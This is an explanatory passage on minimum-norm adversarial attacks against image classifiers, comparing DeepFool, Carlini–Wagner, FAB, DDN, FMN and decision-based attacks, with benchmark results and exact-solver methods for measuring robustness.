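Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the two networks for five more passes over DeepFool's perturbed images, which raised their measured robustness by about 50%. LeNet's test error fell from 1% to 0.8%, whereas training on images from the fast gradient sign method raised it to 4.4%. The researchers suspected that oversized perturbations caused this increase, since some turn one digit into another. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training did lower the resulting robustness. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool, so the networks may have learned to resist only that attack.

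### Why DeepFool can stop too far away

A minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and, if no pixel is at its limit, is perpendicular to the boundary there. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked DeepFool's perturbations against both conditions. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could shrink the perturbations by nearly 10% before the share of fooled images fell sharply, so many end points were well past the boundary. DeepFool overshoots because it accepts the first misclassified point it reaches.

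The angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point was a larger problem. The two should be parallel, which would give a cosine of 1, but DeepFool averaged 0.89 on a small CIFAR-10 network and only 0.14 and 0.21 on two deeper ones. Each linear step moves towards the plane nearest to the current point, and DeepFool does not correct the total perturbation towards the shortest route from the original image.

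Their correction, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection. It runs DeepFool until the label changes and computes the gradient v of the margin between the original class and the new one at the end point. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation r that is parallel to v:

r ← (r·v / ‖v‖₂²)·v

The projected perturbation can't be longer than the old one. If it no longer changes the label, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from the projected point and repeats the projection. A final line search finds where the perturbation crosses the boundary and removes any excess length.

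In the two-pixel example, DeepFool's perturbation is about 13 degrees from perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. Projecting it reduces its length from 0.285 to 0.277, and the line search reduces it to 0.271, which matches the true distance to three decimal places.

The correction made a large difference on an MNIST network trained for robustness. DeepFool fooled the network on 93.4% of the images, with a median ℓ2 norm of 5.31 and 43 gradients per image. SuperDeepFool fooled it on all of them, with a median of 1.37 and 52 gradients. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, SuperDeepFool had a median of 1.34 with 67 gradients, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had a median of 1.35 with 90,000 gradients.

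Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary under certain conditions, including that the gradient changes smoothly. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Pixel limits also complicate the perpendicularity condition, but the projection doesn't account for them, and clipping happens only afterwards.

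### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The other strategy lets an optimiser reduce the size of the perturbation and the chance of failure at the same time. Szegedy and colleagues used this approach for their original search. For a target class t, they minimised

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss is the cross-entropy for class t, which falls as the network assigns that class more probability. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within upper and lower limits. An outer search adjusts c.

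In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a larger c produces a smaller perturbation. The best choice is therefore the largest c that still reaches the target, although they describe the outer search as looking for the smallest. Later papers usually put the constant on the misclassification term instead, and then the smallest successful value is best. With a convex loss, the method would find the true minimum, but a neural network's loss generally isn't convex.

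Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty and changed the loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(the largest zⱼ(x′) with j ≠ t, minus zₜ(x′), −κ).

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0, so f is positive while another class has a higher logit than t and zero once t leads or ties. With a larger κ, the attack searches for an image that the network assigns to class t by a wider margin.

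Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after testing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST instances. Cross-entropy always reached the target, but its perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than those from the logit difference. The difference between two probabilities did even worse, reaching the easiest wrong class on 80% of images and the hardest on only 18%. The perturbations in this test are much longer than those in the paper's main results, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the relative differences are more informative than the absolute lengths.

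The gradients of the probabilities are tiny near the original image, so the search needs a huge constant on the loss term to start moving. Farther out the gradients grow, and the same constant makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term. Carlini and Wagner needed an average constant of about a million for a loss based on the target's probability. Logits work better because they change almost linearly along the straight line from each original to its adversarial image. On that line, the target's logit had a correlation above 0.9 with the distance travelled.

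### Keeping pixels in range and choosing c

Clipping pixels after every step keeps them between 0 and 1, but it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because they don't account for the change that clipping makes to the image. Clipping inside the loss function avoids this but creates flat spots in the loss. When a pixel value is far above 1, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't bring it back.

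Carlini and Wagner replaced each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the resulting pixel always lies between 0 and 1. An exactly black pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner enlarged the factor ½ very slightly. The method for limiting the pixels mattered less than the choice of loss.

The constant c needs a separate search for every image because the smallest value that reaches the boundary depends on the image's margin and gradient. If the margin is linear, m + v·δ, minimising the squared ℓ2 norm plus c times the margin gives δ = −c·v/2, which is too short to reach the boundary until c = 2m/‖v‖₂². For a margin of 1.5 and a gradient of ℓ2 length 1.4, this threshold is 1.53. Doubling every logit halves the threshold without moving the boundary.

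In this linear case, any larger c has the same solution, because f becomes zero at the boundary. For a network, a large c makes the misclassification term outweigh the distance term in the early steps, so the search can end up farther from the original image. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but its perturbations grew longer.

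They therefore used a binary search for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The length of the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the length found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. In the test of the seven losses, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

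Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 grey levels. If rounding undoes the misclassification, a greedy search changes one pixel at a time until the network misclassifies the image again. This search never failed, and the success rates below are for the rounded images.

### Versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack works by elimination. It first runs the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial image. It fixes the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution at its original value and reruns the ℓ2 attack on the rest, starting from the previous solution. It repeats these steps until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels that worked. A different order of elimination might have left a smaller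 set.

The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the optimiser reduces one while the other grows, then switches, and makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a cap τ:

c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The cap τ on each pixel's change starts at 1. If every pixel's change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again. Otherwise, it stops.

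### The sizes found on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images on a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy. They tried all nine wrong classes for each image and reported results for the closest class, the average over classes and the hardest class. The mean distance for the closest class estimates the untargeted distance. Their own attacks succeeded every time.

| Attack and measure | Closest class | Average class | Hardest class |
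|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, pixels changed (ℓ0) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| The same ℓ2 results as root-mean-square change | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 2.11 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% success) | 0% success |
| Iterated gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

DeepFool has only one figure because it is an untargeted attack. It also succeeded on every image, but its mean perturbation was 55% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. In ℓ∞, the improvement came mostly from taking more than one step. The iterated sign method takes many small gradient-sign steps, and its perturbations for the closest class were almost as small as the Carlini–Wagner attack's.

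The mean ℓ∞ change of 0.13 is about 33 grey levels. Even so, nearly all the altered digits in the paper's ℓ2 examples look the same as the originals. One of the few exceptions is a 7 that the network classifies as a 6. The ℓ0 changes are easy to see because the few altered pixels change a lot.

### Cost and sensitivity to settings

Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison on a newly trained network with the same architecture, again using the first 1,000 test images. They gave the Carlini–Wagner attack nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, and also ran it with only 100 steps in total:

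| Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine values of c | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 |
| Carlini–Wagner, four values of c, 25 steps each | 100% | 1.74 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner, one fixed c, 100 steps | 99.4% | 1.59 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.97 | 98 |

The full Carlini–Wagner attack took about 14 minutes for the 1,000 images on a 2017 graphics card. With 100 steps, it still found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, but only after the experimenters had searched a grid of learning rates and constants for values that suited MNIST. With one fixed c, this short version reached the hardest wrong class for only 31.7% of images, compared with 100% for the full search.

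A fixed c works poorly because the best value varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a factor of about 65,000, and was often higher for adversarially trained networks.

DeepFool has almost no settings to tune, but its results can depend on the code. Its success rate was 100% in Carlini and Wagner's experiment and 75.4% in Rony and colleagues' experiment, which used the version in the Foolbox software library. The networks were trained separately, so the code may not fully explain the difference. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 attack implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. Many implementations returned the last image they tried instead of the best one.

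Such differences can make a network look far more robust than it is. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, the robust accuracy of Rony and colleagues' network was 81.8% when measured with DeepFool but 42.1% with the full Carlini–Wagner attack.

The Carlini–Wagner attack can also fail badly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that it succeeded on only 4.63% of images, despite using 90,000 gradients per image, on the robustly trained MNIST network where SuperDeepFool found a median of 1.37. They don't explain the failure, but anyone relying on the Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have judged the network much more robust than it was.

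Tiny probability gradients can also make an attack fail completely. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop nearly all attacks. Distillation made the logits of their MNIST network about 80 times larger, so the gradients of the probabilities rounded to zero. DeepFool and the L-BFGS method both failed. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on every image, with mean ℓ2 norms of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9 for the closest, average and hardest class, only modestly larger than for the undistilled network.

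### How each attack stops at a local minimum

Both attacks follow the gradient, so they can settle at a boundary point that is closer to the image than its neighbours but farther than another part of the boundary. In the earlier network with two pixels and two hidden units, DeepFool's first step from the image (0.5, 0.5) reaches the boundary at (0.15, 0.15), 0.495 away, and the overshoot carries it across. The perturbation is already perpendicular to the boundary there, so SuperDeepFool's projection changes nothing. But the closest boundary point is (0.45, 0.75), 0.255 away. An attack must brighten x₂ to reach it, but the gradient at the original image points towards darkening x₂, because the second hidden unit stays off until x₂ passes 0.6.

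The Carlini–Wagner attack has the same problem if it starts from the original image. With c below 0.7, it moves part of the way towards (0.15, 0.15) and stops before the label changes. The binary search then raises c until the attack reaches the same distant boundary point.

Carlini and Wagner address this by starting from several random points around the image, no farther away than the best adversarial example found so far. In the two-pixel example, about 37% of such points have x₂ above 0.6. There the second hidden unit is on, and descent with a suitable c leads to the closer boundary point, so a few random starts would almost certainly be enough. With 784 pixels, the starting points that lead to the true minimum may fill only a tiny part of the region, so even many restarts can miss it.

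Running different attacks and keeping the smallest result for each image can reveal some of these failures. When Rony and colleagues combined DeepFool, the full Carlini–Wagner attack and their own method, the mean ℓ2 norm on the ordinary MNIST network fell from 1.396 to 1.378, so the Carlini–Wagner attack had missed a smaller perturbation on some images. The remaining error could still be large, because all three methods follow local gradients and can miss the same part of the boundary.

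## Which later attacks come closer to the minimum?

Attacks published since 2018 mostly search close to the decision boundary, instead of using a constant to balance the size of the perturbation against misclassification. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, they find perturbations only slightly smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but they need far fewer gradient computations. The improvement is much larger on networks trained for robustness. Pintor, Roli and colleagues ran five attacks with 1,000 forward passes each in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). On an ordinary network, the median ℓ2 distances were between 1.41 and 1.49. On a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the Carlini–Wagner attack's median was 4.22, and the lowest median was 1.23.

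### Projecting within the pixel limits

DeepFool moves to the linearised boundary, clips the result and stops at the first misclassified image. Croce and Hein (2020) changed all three steps in their attack FAB, described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, FAB linearises the nine margins at the current point xᵢ and picks the class whose plane is nearest. For a point y, it then computes P(y), the closest point to y that lies on this plane and has every pixel between 0 and 1, using the sorting calculation that Hein and Andriushchenko used for a single step. If no such point exists, P(y) is the corner of the pixel range closest to the plane.

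FAB projects both the current point and the original image x, then mixes the results:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip((1 − α)(xᵢ + η·δᵢ) + α(x + η·δ₀)), where δᵢ = P(xᵢ) − xᵢ and δ₀ = P(x) − x.

The factor η is a small overshoot, 1.05 on MNIST. The weight α is ‖δᵢ‖ / (‖δᵢ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at 0.1. The plane approximates the boundary well only near xᵢ, so most of the weight stays there, and the rest pulls the search towards the original image.

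If the network misclassifies the new point, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there. After the last iteration, a short search along the line to the original image removes any remaining overshoot.

In the earlier two-pixel example with margin x₁x₂ − 0.1 and image (0.8, 0.4), DeepFool's perturbation has length 0.285. FAB's second step reaches a misclassified point 0.281 from the image. After the move back, its third step reaches one 0.280 from the image. Each further cycle makes the perturbation more nearly perpendicular to the boundary, so its length approaches the true distance of 0.271.

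Croce and Hein tested FAB on three MNIST networks, with 100 iterations from each of 100 starting points. The first start is the original image, and the others are random points at half the best distance found so far. The mean sizes were:

| Network | Norm | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
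| Trained against ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 0.078 | – | 0.066 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ∞ | 0.508 | – | 0.326 |
| Trained against ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ | 0.249 | – | 0.170 |

These means leave out the images on which an attack failed, so they make unreliable attacks look better than they are. On the network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 size 3 or less for 46.8% of the images, while FAB found one of size 2.5 or less for every image.

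FAB also needed restarts on that network. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, robust accuracy was 47.0% with one starting point, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with a hundred. A single run therefore stopped at a distant local minimum on many images.

### Following the boundary inwards

An attack can also start on the far side of the boundary. In 2019, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced what later papers call the Brendel–Bethge attack. It begins with the nearest image in the data that the network assigns to another class and uses up to ten bisections to find the boundary between that image and the original. It then moves along the boundary towards the original x. From the current point y, with margin m and gradient v, the next step s solves

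minimise ‖y + s − x‖ₚ subject to v·s = −m, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and 0 ≤ yᵢ + sᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The first condition keeps the point on the linearised boundary. The paper omits the minus sign from this condition, which would double the margin instead of cancelling it. The second condition limits the step to a trust region, a neighbourhood small enough for the linearisation to hold. Standard solvers were too slow and unstable for a problem with so many pixels, so the researchers derived their own for each of the four norms.

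The two-pixel network with two hidden units shows why the starting point matters. Gradient attacks from (0.5, 0.5) stop at (0.15, 0.15) and miss the closest boundary point, (0.45, 0.75). If the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from the misclassified image (0.5, 1), bisection reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.76), where the second hidden unit is on. The next step lands on (0.45, 0.75) if the trust region allows a step of length 0.051. If the attack instead starts from the all-black image, which this network also misclassifies, bisection leads to (0.15, 0.15) and the attack stays there.

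### Growing and shrinking the allowed norm

Rony and colleagues' attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), avoids the Carlini–Wagner constant in a different way. It takes a gradient step that raises the loss, then rescales the perturbation to an ℓ2 size of ε. If the network misclassifies the current point, the next ε is slightly smaller; otherwise it is slightly larger. The gradient steps move the perturbation around a sphere of radius ε towards points the network is more likely to misclassify, while the changes to ε bring the sphere's surface close to the decision boundary.

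Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to all four norms in the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN):

```
δ = 0, best = none
repeat K times:
    m = logit margin at x + δ
    v = gradient of m at x + δ
    if m ≥ 0 and best is none:  ε = ‖δ‖_p + m / ‖v‖_q
    if m ≥ 0 and best exists:   ε = (1 + γ)·ε
    if m < 0:
        best = the smaller of best and δ
        ε = min((1 - γ)·ε, ‖best‖_p)
    δ = δ - α·v / ‖v‖₂
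    δ = project δ to norm at most ε
    δ = clip(x + δ) - x
    reduce γ and α
return best
```

Until FMN finds a misclassified image, it sets ε from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, calculated with the dual norm of the gradient. After that, it raises and lowers ε around this distance by a fraction γ, which declines from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 so that the swings shrink and the search can settle.

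FMN's projection shortens a perturbation only if it is larger than ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. For ℓ0, their projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. FMN also uses the logit margin as its loss instead of DDN's cross-entropy.

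### Using only the predicted label

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, removed the need for gradients altogether. Their Boundary Attack observes only which class the network predicts. In its untargeted form, it starts from random noise that the network misclassifies and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction and move sideways, at a constant distance from the original image.
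2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original image.
3. Keep the new point if the label is wrong there too; otherwise return to the old one.

The attack adjusts its step lengths according to how often its moves succeed. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably at that scale, and the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed, and it has converged when the inward step approaches zero.

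Brendel and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with Carlini and Wagner's architecture. They reported the median squared change per pixel. Multiplying this by 784 and taking the square root gives a median ℓ2 norm of 1.31 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 1.68 for the Boundary Attack (from a reported 0.0036) and 1.84 for DeepFool. In a targeted test, where each digit had to be classified as the next one, the medians were 1.94 for Carlini–Wagner and 2.26 for the Boundary Attack.

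Using only the predicted label, the Boundary Attack got within about 28% of the Carlini–Wagner distance, but it needed far more computation. On an ImageNet network, it averaged 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack can also work where gradients are useless. On a defensively distilled MNIST network, its median distance was 1.81, close to its result without distillation.

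An attack that makes random moves can still end in a local minimum. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it converged to two different perturbations. If the reported distances are mean squared changes, as they are elsewhere in the paper, one perturbation was about 1.5 times as long as the other.

### The attacks compared on MNIST

The broadest comparison among these papers is the 2021 one by Pintor and colleagues, which used 1,000 test images and four MNIST networks. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation from all the runs. The total cost was therefore at least ten times the 1,000 forward passes of a single run. The medians were:

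| Network | Norm | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 4.22 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Trained against ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ2 | 2.62 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| Trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness | ℓ2 | 2.97 | – | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 0.138 | – | 0.138 | – | 0.134 |
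| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ∞ | 0.337 | – | 0.330 | – | 0.339 |
| Trained against ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ | 0.233 | – | 0.227 | – | 0.226 |
| Trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness | ℓ∞ | 0.421 | – | 0.402 | – | 0.404 |

On the ordinary network, the largest ℓ2 median is 6% above the smallest. This suggests that the attacks are near the minimum, but doesn't prove it. On the network trained for certified robustness, FAB's median is nearly four times DDN's, so testing with FAB alone would have greatly overstated the network's ℓ2 robustness.

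On the ordinary network, FMN's median ℓ2 perturbation is 1.41, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.050 per pixel, and its median ℓ∞ perturbation is 0.134. Both changes are well above 0.01 of the pixel range. Its median ℓ1 perturbation is 5.57, which is a mean absolute change of 0.0071 per pixel. So the median image on this network can be misclassified with a mean absolute change under 0.01, but the same hasn't been shown for the root-mean-square or maximum change.

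The new attacks also converged faster. On the ordinary network, FAB, DDN, FMN and Brendel–Bethge needed an average of 12 to 20 queries to come within 10% of their final ℓ2 result, while Carlini–Wagner needed 110. But the ranking by median ℓ2 distance depends on tuning. When each attack had to use the same settings for every image, DDN had the lowest median on the ordinary network, 1.47, and FMN's rose to 1.61.

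The 2019 experiments by Brendel and colleagues also used 1,000 images per network, with five repetitions of each attack and up to 96 settings for Carlini–Wagner. Their median ℓ2 sizes on MNIST, with targeted results in brackets, were:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | 3.24 (4.79) | 1.59 (2.22) | 1.15 (1.70) |
| Trained for provable robustness | 2.78 (4.06) | 1.95 (2.89) | 1.62 (2.31) |
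| Defensively distilled | 1.09 (2.09) | 1.07 (2.09) | 1.07 (2.05) |

The first network in this table appears to be the same public model as the ℓ∞-trained one in the other two papers. The median ℓ2 perturbation found by the Brendel–Bethge attack on this network was 1.15 in 2019 but 1.34 in 2021. FAB's median was 1.36 with three random starts in the 2021 comparison, but about 1.14 with a hundred starts, interpolated from Croce and Hein's robust accuracies.

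The ℓ0 results differ even more. The 2019 paper reports changed pixels as a fraction of the image. Its median for Brendel–Bethge is 0.07143, or 56 pixels. In 2021, the same attack found a median of 8 pixels. The number of restarts, the settings and the code can therefore matter more than the choice among the newer attacks.

### Judging closeness to an unknown minimum

You can't tell from an attack's result how much smaller the true minimum might be. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues therefore compare the distance each attack finds for an image with a reference distance d*, the smallest that any attack in a large pool found for that image.

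To make the comparison fair, AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass and stops an attack that exceeds its budget. It also saves the best misclassified image seen during the run. In the process, Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in existing attack code.

Their optimality index compares areas under robustness–perturbation curves. Let ε₀ be the largest reference distance, ρ(0) the accuracy on unmodified images, A the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the curve drawn from the reference distances. Then

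index = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

For each image that the network originally classifies correctly, the attack's per-image score is ε₀ − d, where d is its distance, or 0 if d is larger than ε₀. The index is the sum of these scores divided by the same sum for the reference distances. An index of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means that it found nothing below ε₀. Averaging the index over several networks gives a global score.

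Suppose a network classifies three images correctly and the pool contains two attacks:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| Attack B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Best for each image | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Here ε₀ is 2.0. The reference distances score 1.0 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, attack A scores 1.0 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4, and attack B scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. Dividing each attack's total by 1.8 gives its index.

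If a third attack fails on the first two images but finds a distance of 1.0 on image 3, the reference distances become 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, ε₀ falls to 1.2, and the reference total becomes 0.4. Attack A then scores 0.2, which gives it an index of 0.5. Attack B scores 0, and its index drops from 0.89 to 0, so the ranking reverses even though neither attack's perturbations have changed.

The index therefore measures closeness to the best known result, and a better attack can lower the scores of earlier ones. An attack may also have a high index even though its distances are noticeably larger than the reference distances. If the average reference distance is 1.4 and the hardest image has a distance of 6, an attack that overshoots by 0.07 on every image still scores about 98.5%.

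### Dividing a budget among attacks

Running several attacks on every image multiplies the computation required. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues treated the choice of attacks as a problem of allocating limited computation. Their pool contained seven attacks, including DDN and FMN, with restarts from random points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They limited each run to 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes separately, and recorded the distance every ten queries.

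A greedy algorithm then divides the total budget. It starts with no attacks and, at each step, adds a run or extends an existing one, choosing the option that raises the average optimality index most per extra query. For example, it would choose a gain of 0.3 percentage points for 100 queries over a gain of 1 point for 500. It stops when the budget runs out or no option improves the index.

Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The choice depended heavily on the norm. In the ℓ∞ ensembles, FMN received up to 1,000 queries, and variants of projected gradient descent received most of the rest. In ℓ2, the algorithm selected newer attacks rather than FMN or DDN.

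They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes FAB and sets the rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. AutoAttack tests a single perturbation size, so they ran it at ten sizes per network and joined the results with straight lines. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles did as follows on the 13 held-out networks:

| Norm | Optimality index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at the standard size no higher than AutoAttack's | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
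|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensembles did best in ℓ2, while AutoAttack kept a slight lead at the standard perturbation size in ℓ∞. The comparison by index somewhat favours the ensembles, because the reference distances came from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles and excluded AutoAttack's results. The linear interpolation adds further error to AutoAttack's curve.

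All these 2026 experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST figures above for FAB, Brendel–Bethge, DDN, FMN and the Boundary Attack date from 2018 to 2021, and the newer ensembles might lower them. The pool contained only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't reliably evaluate defences that make gradients useless, and they suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

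### One perturbation size or the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues argue against ranking networks at a single ε because the order can change at other values. Besides the shifts on CIFAR-10, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking as ε varied. However, the researchers observed only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed at an ε larger than the standard one, so the standard ℓ∞ ranking was a fairly good guide to larger perturbations on these networks.

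Their alternative score divides the area under a network's curve by the area under a composite curve, which uses the largest distance any tested network achieved for each image. This avoids choosing an ε, but robustness to large perturbations can offset weakness against small ones. The score also depends on which networks and attacks are included in the comparison.

They also propose rejecting a new network early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new network's curve, so they wouldn't change the ranking under this ensemble. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it enough to reverse the order.

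A fixed ε is useful when a system must withstand changes of up to a given size. If that size is 0.3 per pixel, users need to know what happens at 0.3, which an average over other sizes doesn't show. A fixed size also makes the search easier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps that raise the loss and shrinks any perturbation larger than ε back to the allowed size. It can use the whole allowance to cause a wrong answer, without having to find the smallest perturbation that would do so.

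Croce and Hein's MNIST experiments contain strong evidence for this view. On the network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, they compared FAB with PGD and a related fixed-size method, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA). FAB and PGD each had 100 starts, and DAA had 50. The robust accuracies were:

| ℓ∞ size ε | DAA | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 87.2% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| 0.325 | 64.2% | 64.7% | 81.3% |
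| 0.350 | 11.7% | 13.8% | 23.8% |

For about 17% of the images, the fixed-size attacks found an adversarial example at 0.325 that FAB missed. But another minimum-norm attack, Brendel–Bethge, did better than PGD on what appears to be the same network. At ε = 0.33, Brendel and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 49.1% with Brendel–Bethge and 60.1% with PGD.

The gap is also much smaller when expressed as a distance. Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance of about 0.332 for PGD and 0.339 for FAB, a difference of less than two grey levels. Robust accuracy falls so steeply around 0.325 that a small error in distance produces a large error in accuracy at that size. A fixed-size attack is therefore better for measuring accuracy there, but FAB's error matters much less for estimating the typical distance.

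Fixed-size attacks are slow for measuring the whole curve. Croce and Hein's PGD runs took 3,825 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images at five sizes, while FAB took 1,613 seconds with 100 starts and gave a distance for every image. PGD could save time by skipping images already misclassified at a smaller size. The two can also be combined by tracing the curve with a minimum-norm attack and then checking the most important sizes with a fixed-size attack.

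## How can the smallest perturbation be computed exactly?

A solver can find the true minimum for a ReLU network because the network divides the image space into regions and is linear within each one. Finding the closest point on the decision boundary within one region is a standard optimisation problem, and the smallest distance found across all regions is the true minimum. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, so exact solvers avoid visiting most of them by ruling out many at once. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used an exact solver on a small MNIST network and found that the Carlini–Wagner attack produced perturbations about 12% larger than the true minimum on average. Newer solvers handle much larger networks, but they mostly check whether an image is safe at one chosen perturbation size.

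### The two-pixel network, region by region

Once the on/off state of every hidden unit is fixed, the logits are linear functions of the pixels. The images that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, because each unit switches where a weighted sum of the pixels reaches zero.

The earlier network with two pixels and two hidden units has the margin

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.6) − 0.1.

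Two units allow four patterns. For each one, this table gives the misclassified or tied point closest to the image (0.5, 0.5):

| First unit | Second unit | Margin in the region | Closest point | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 | (0.15, 0.15) | 0.495 |
| on | on | x₁ − 5x₂ + 3.3 | (0.45, 0.75) | 0.255 |
| off | off | −0.1 everywhere | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.566 |
| off | on | no such images | – | – |

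The last pattern would need x₂ above 0.6 and x₁ + x₂ below 0.2, which is impossible when no pixel is negative.

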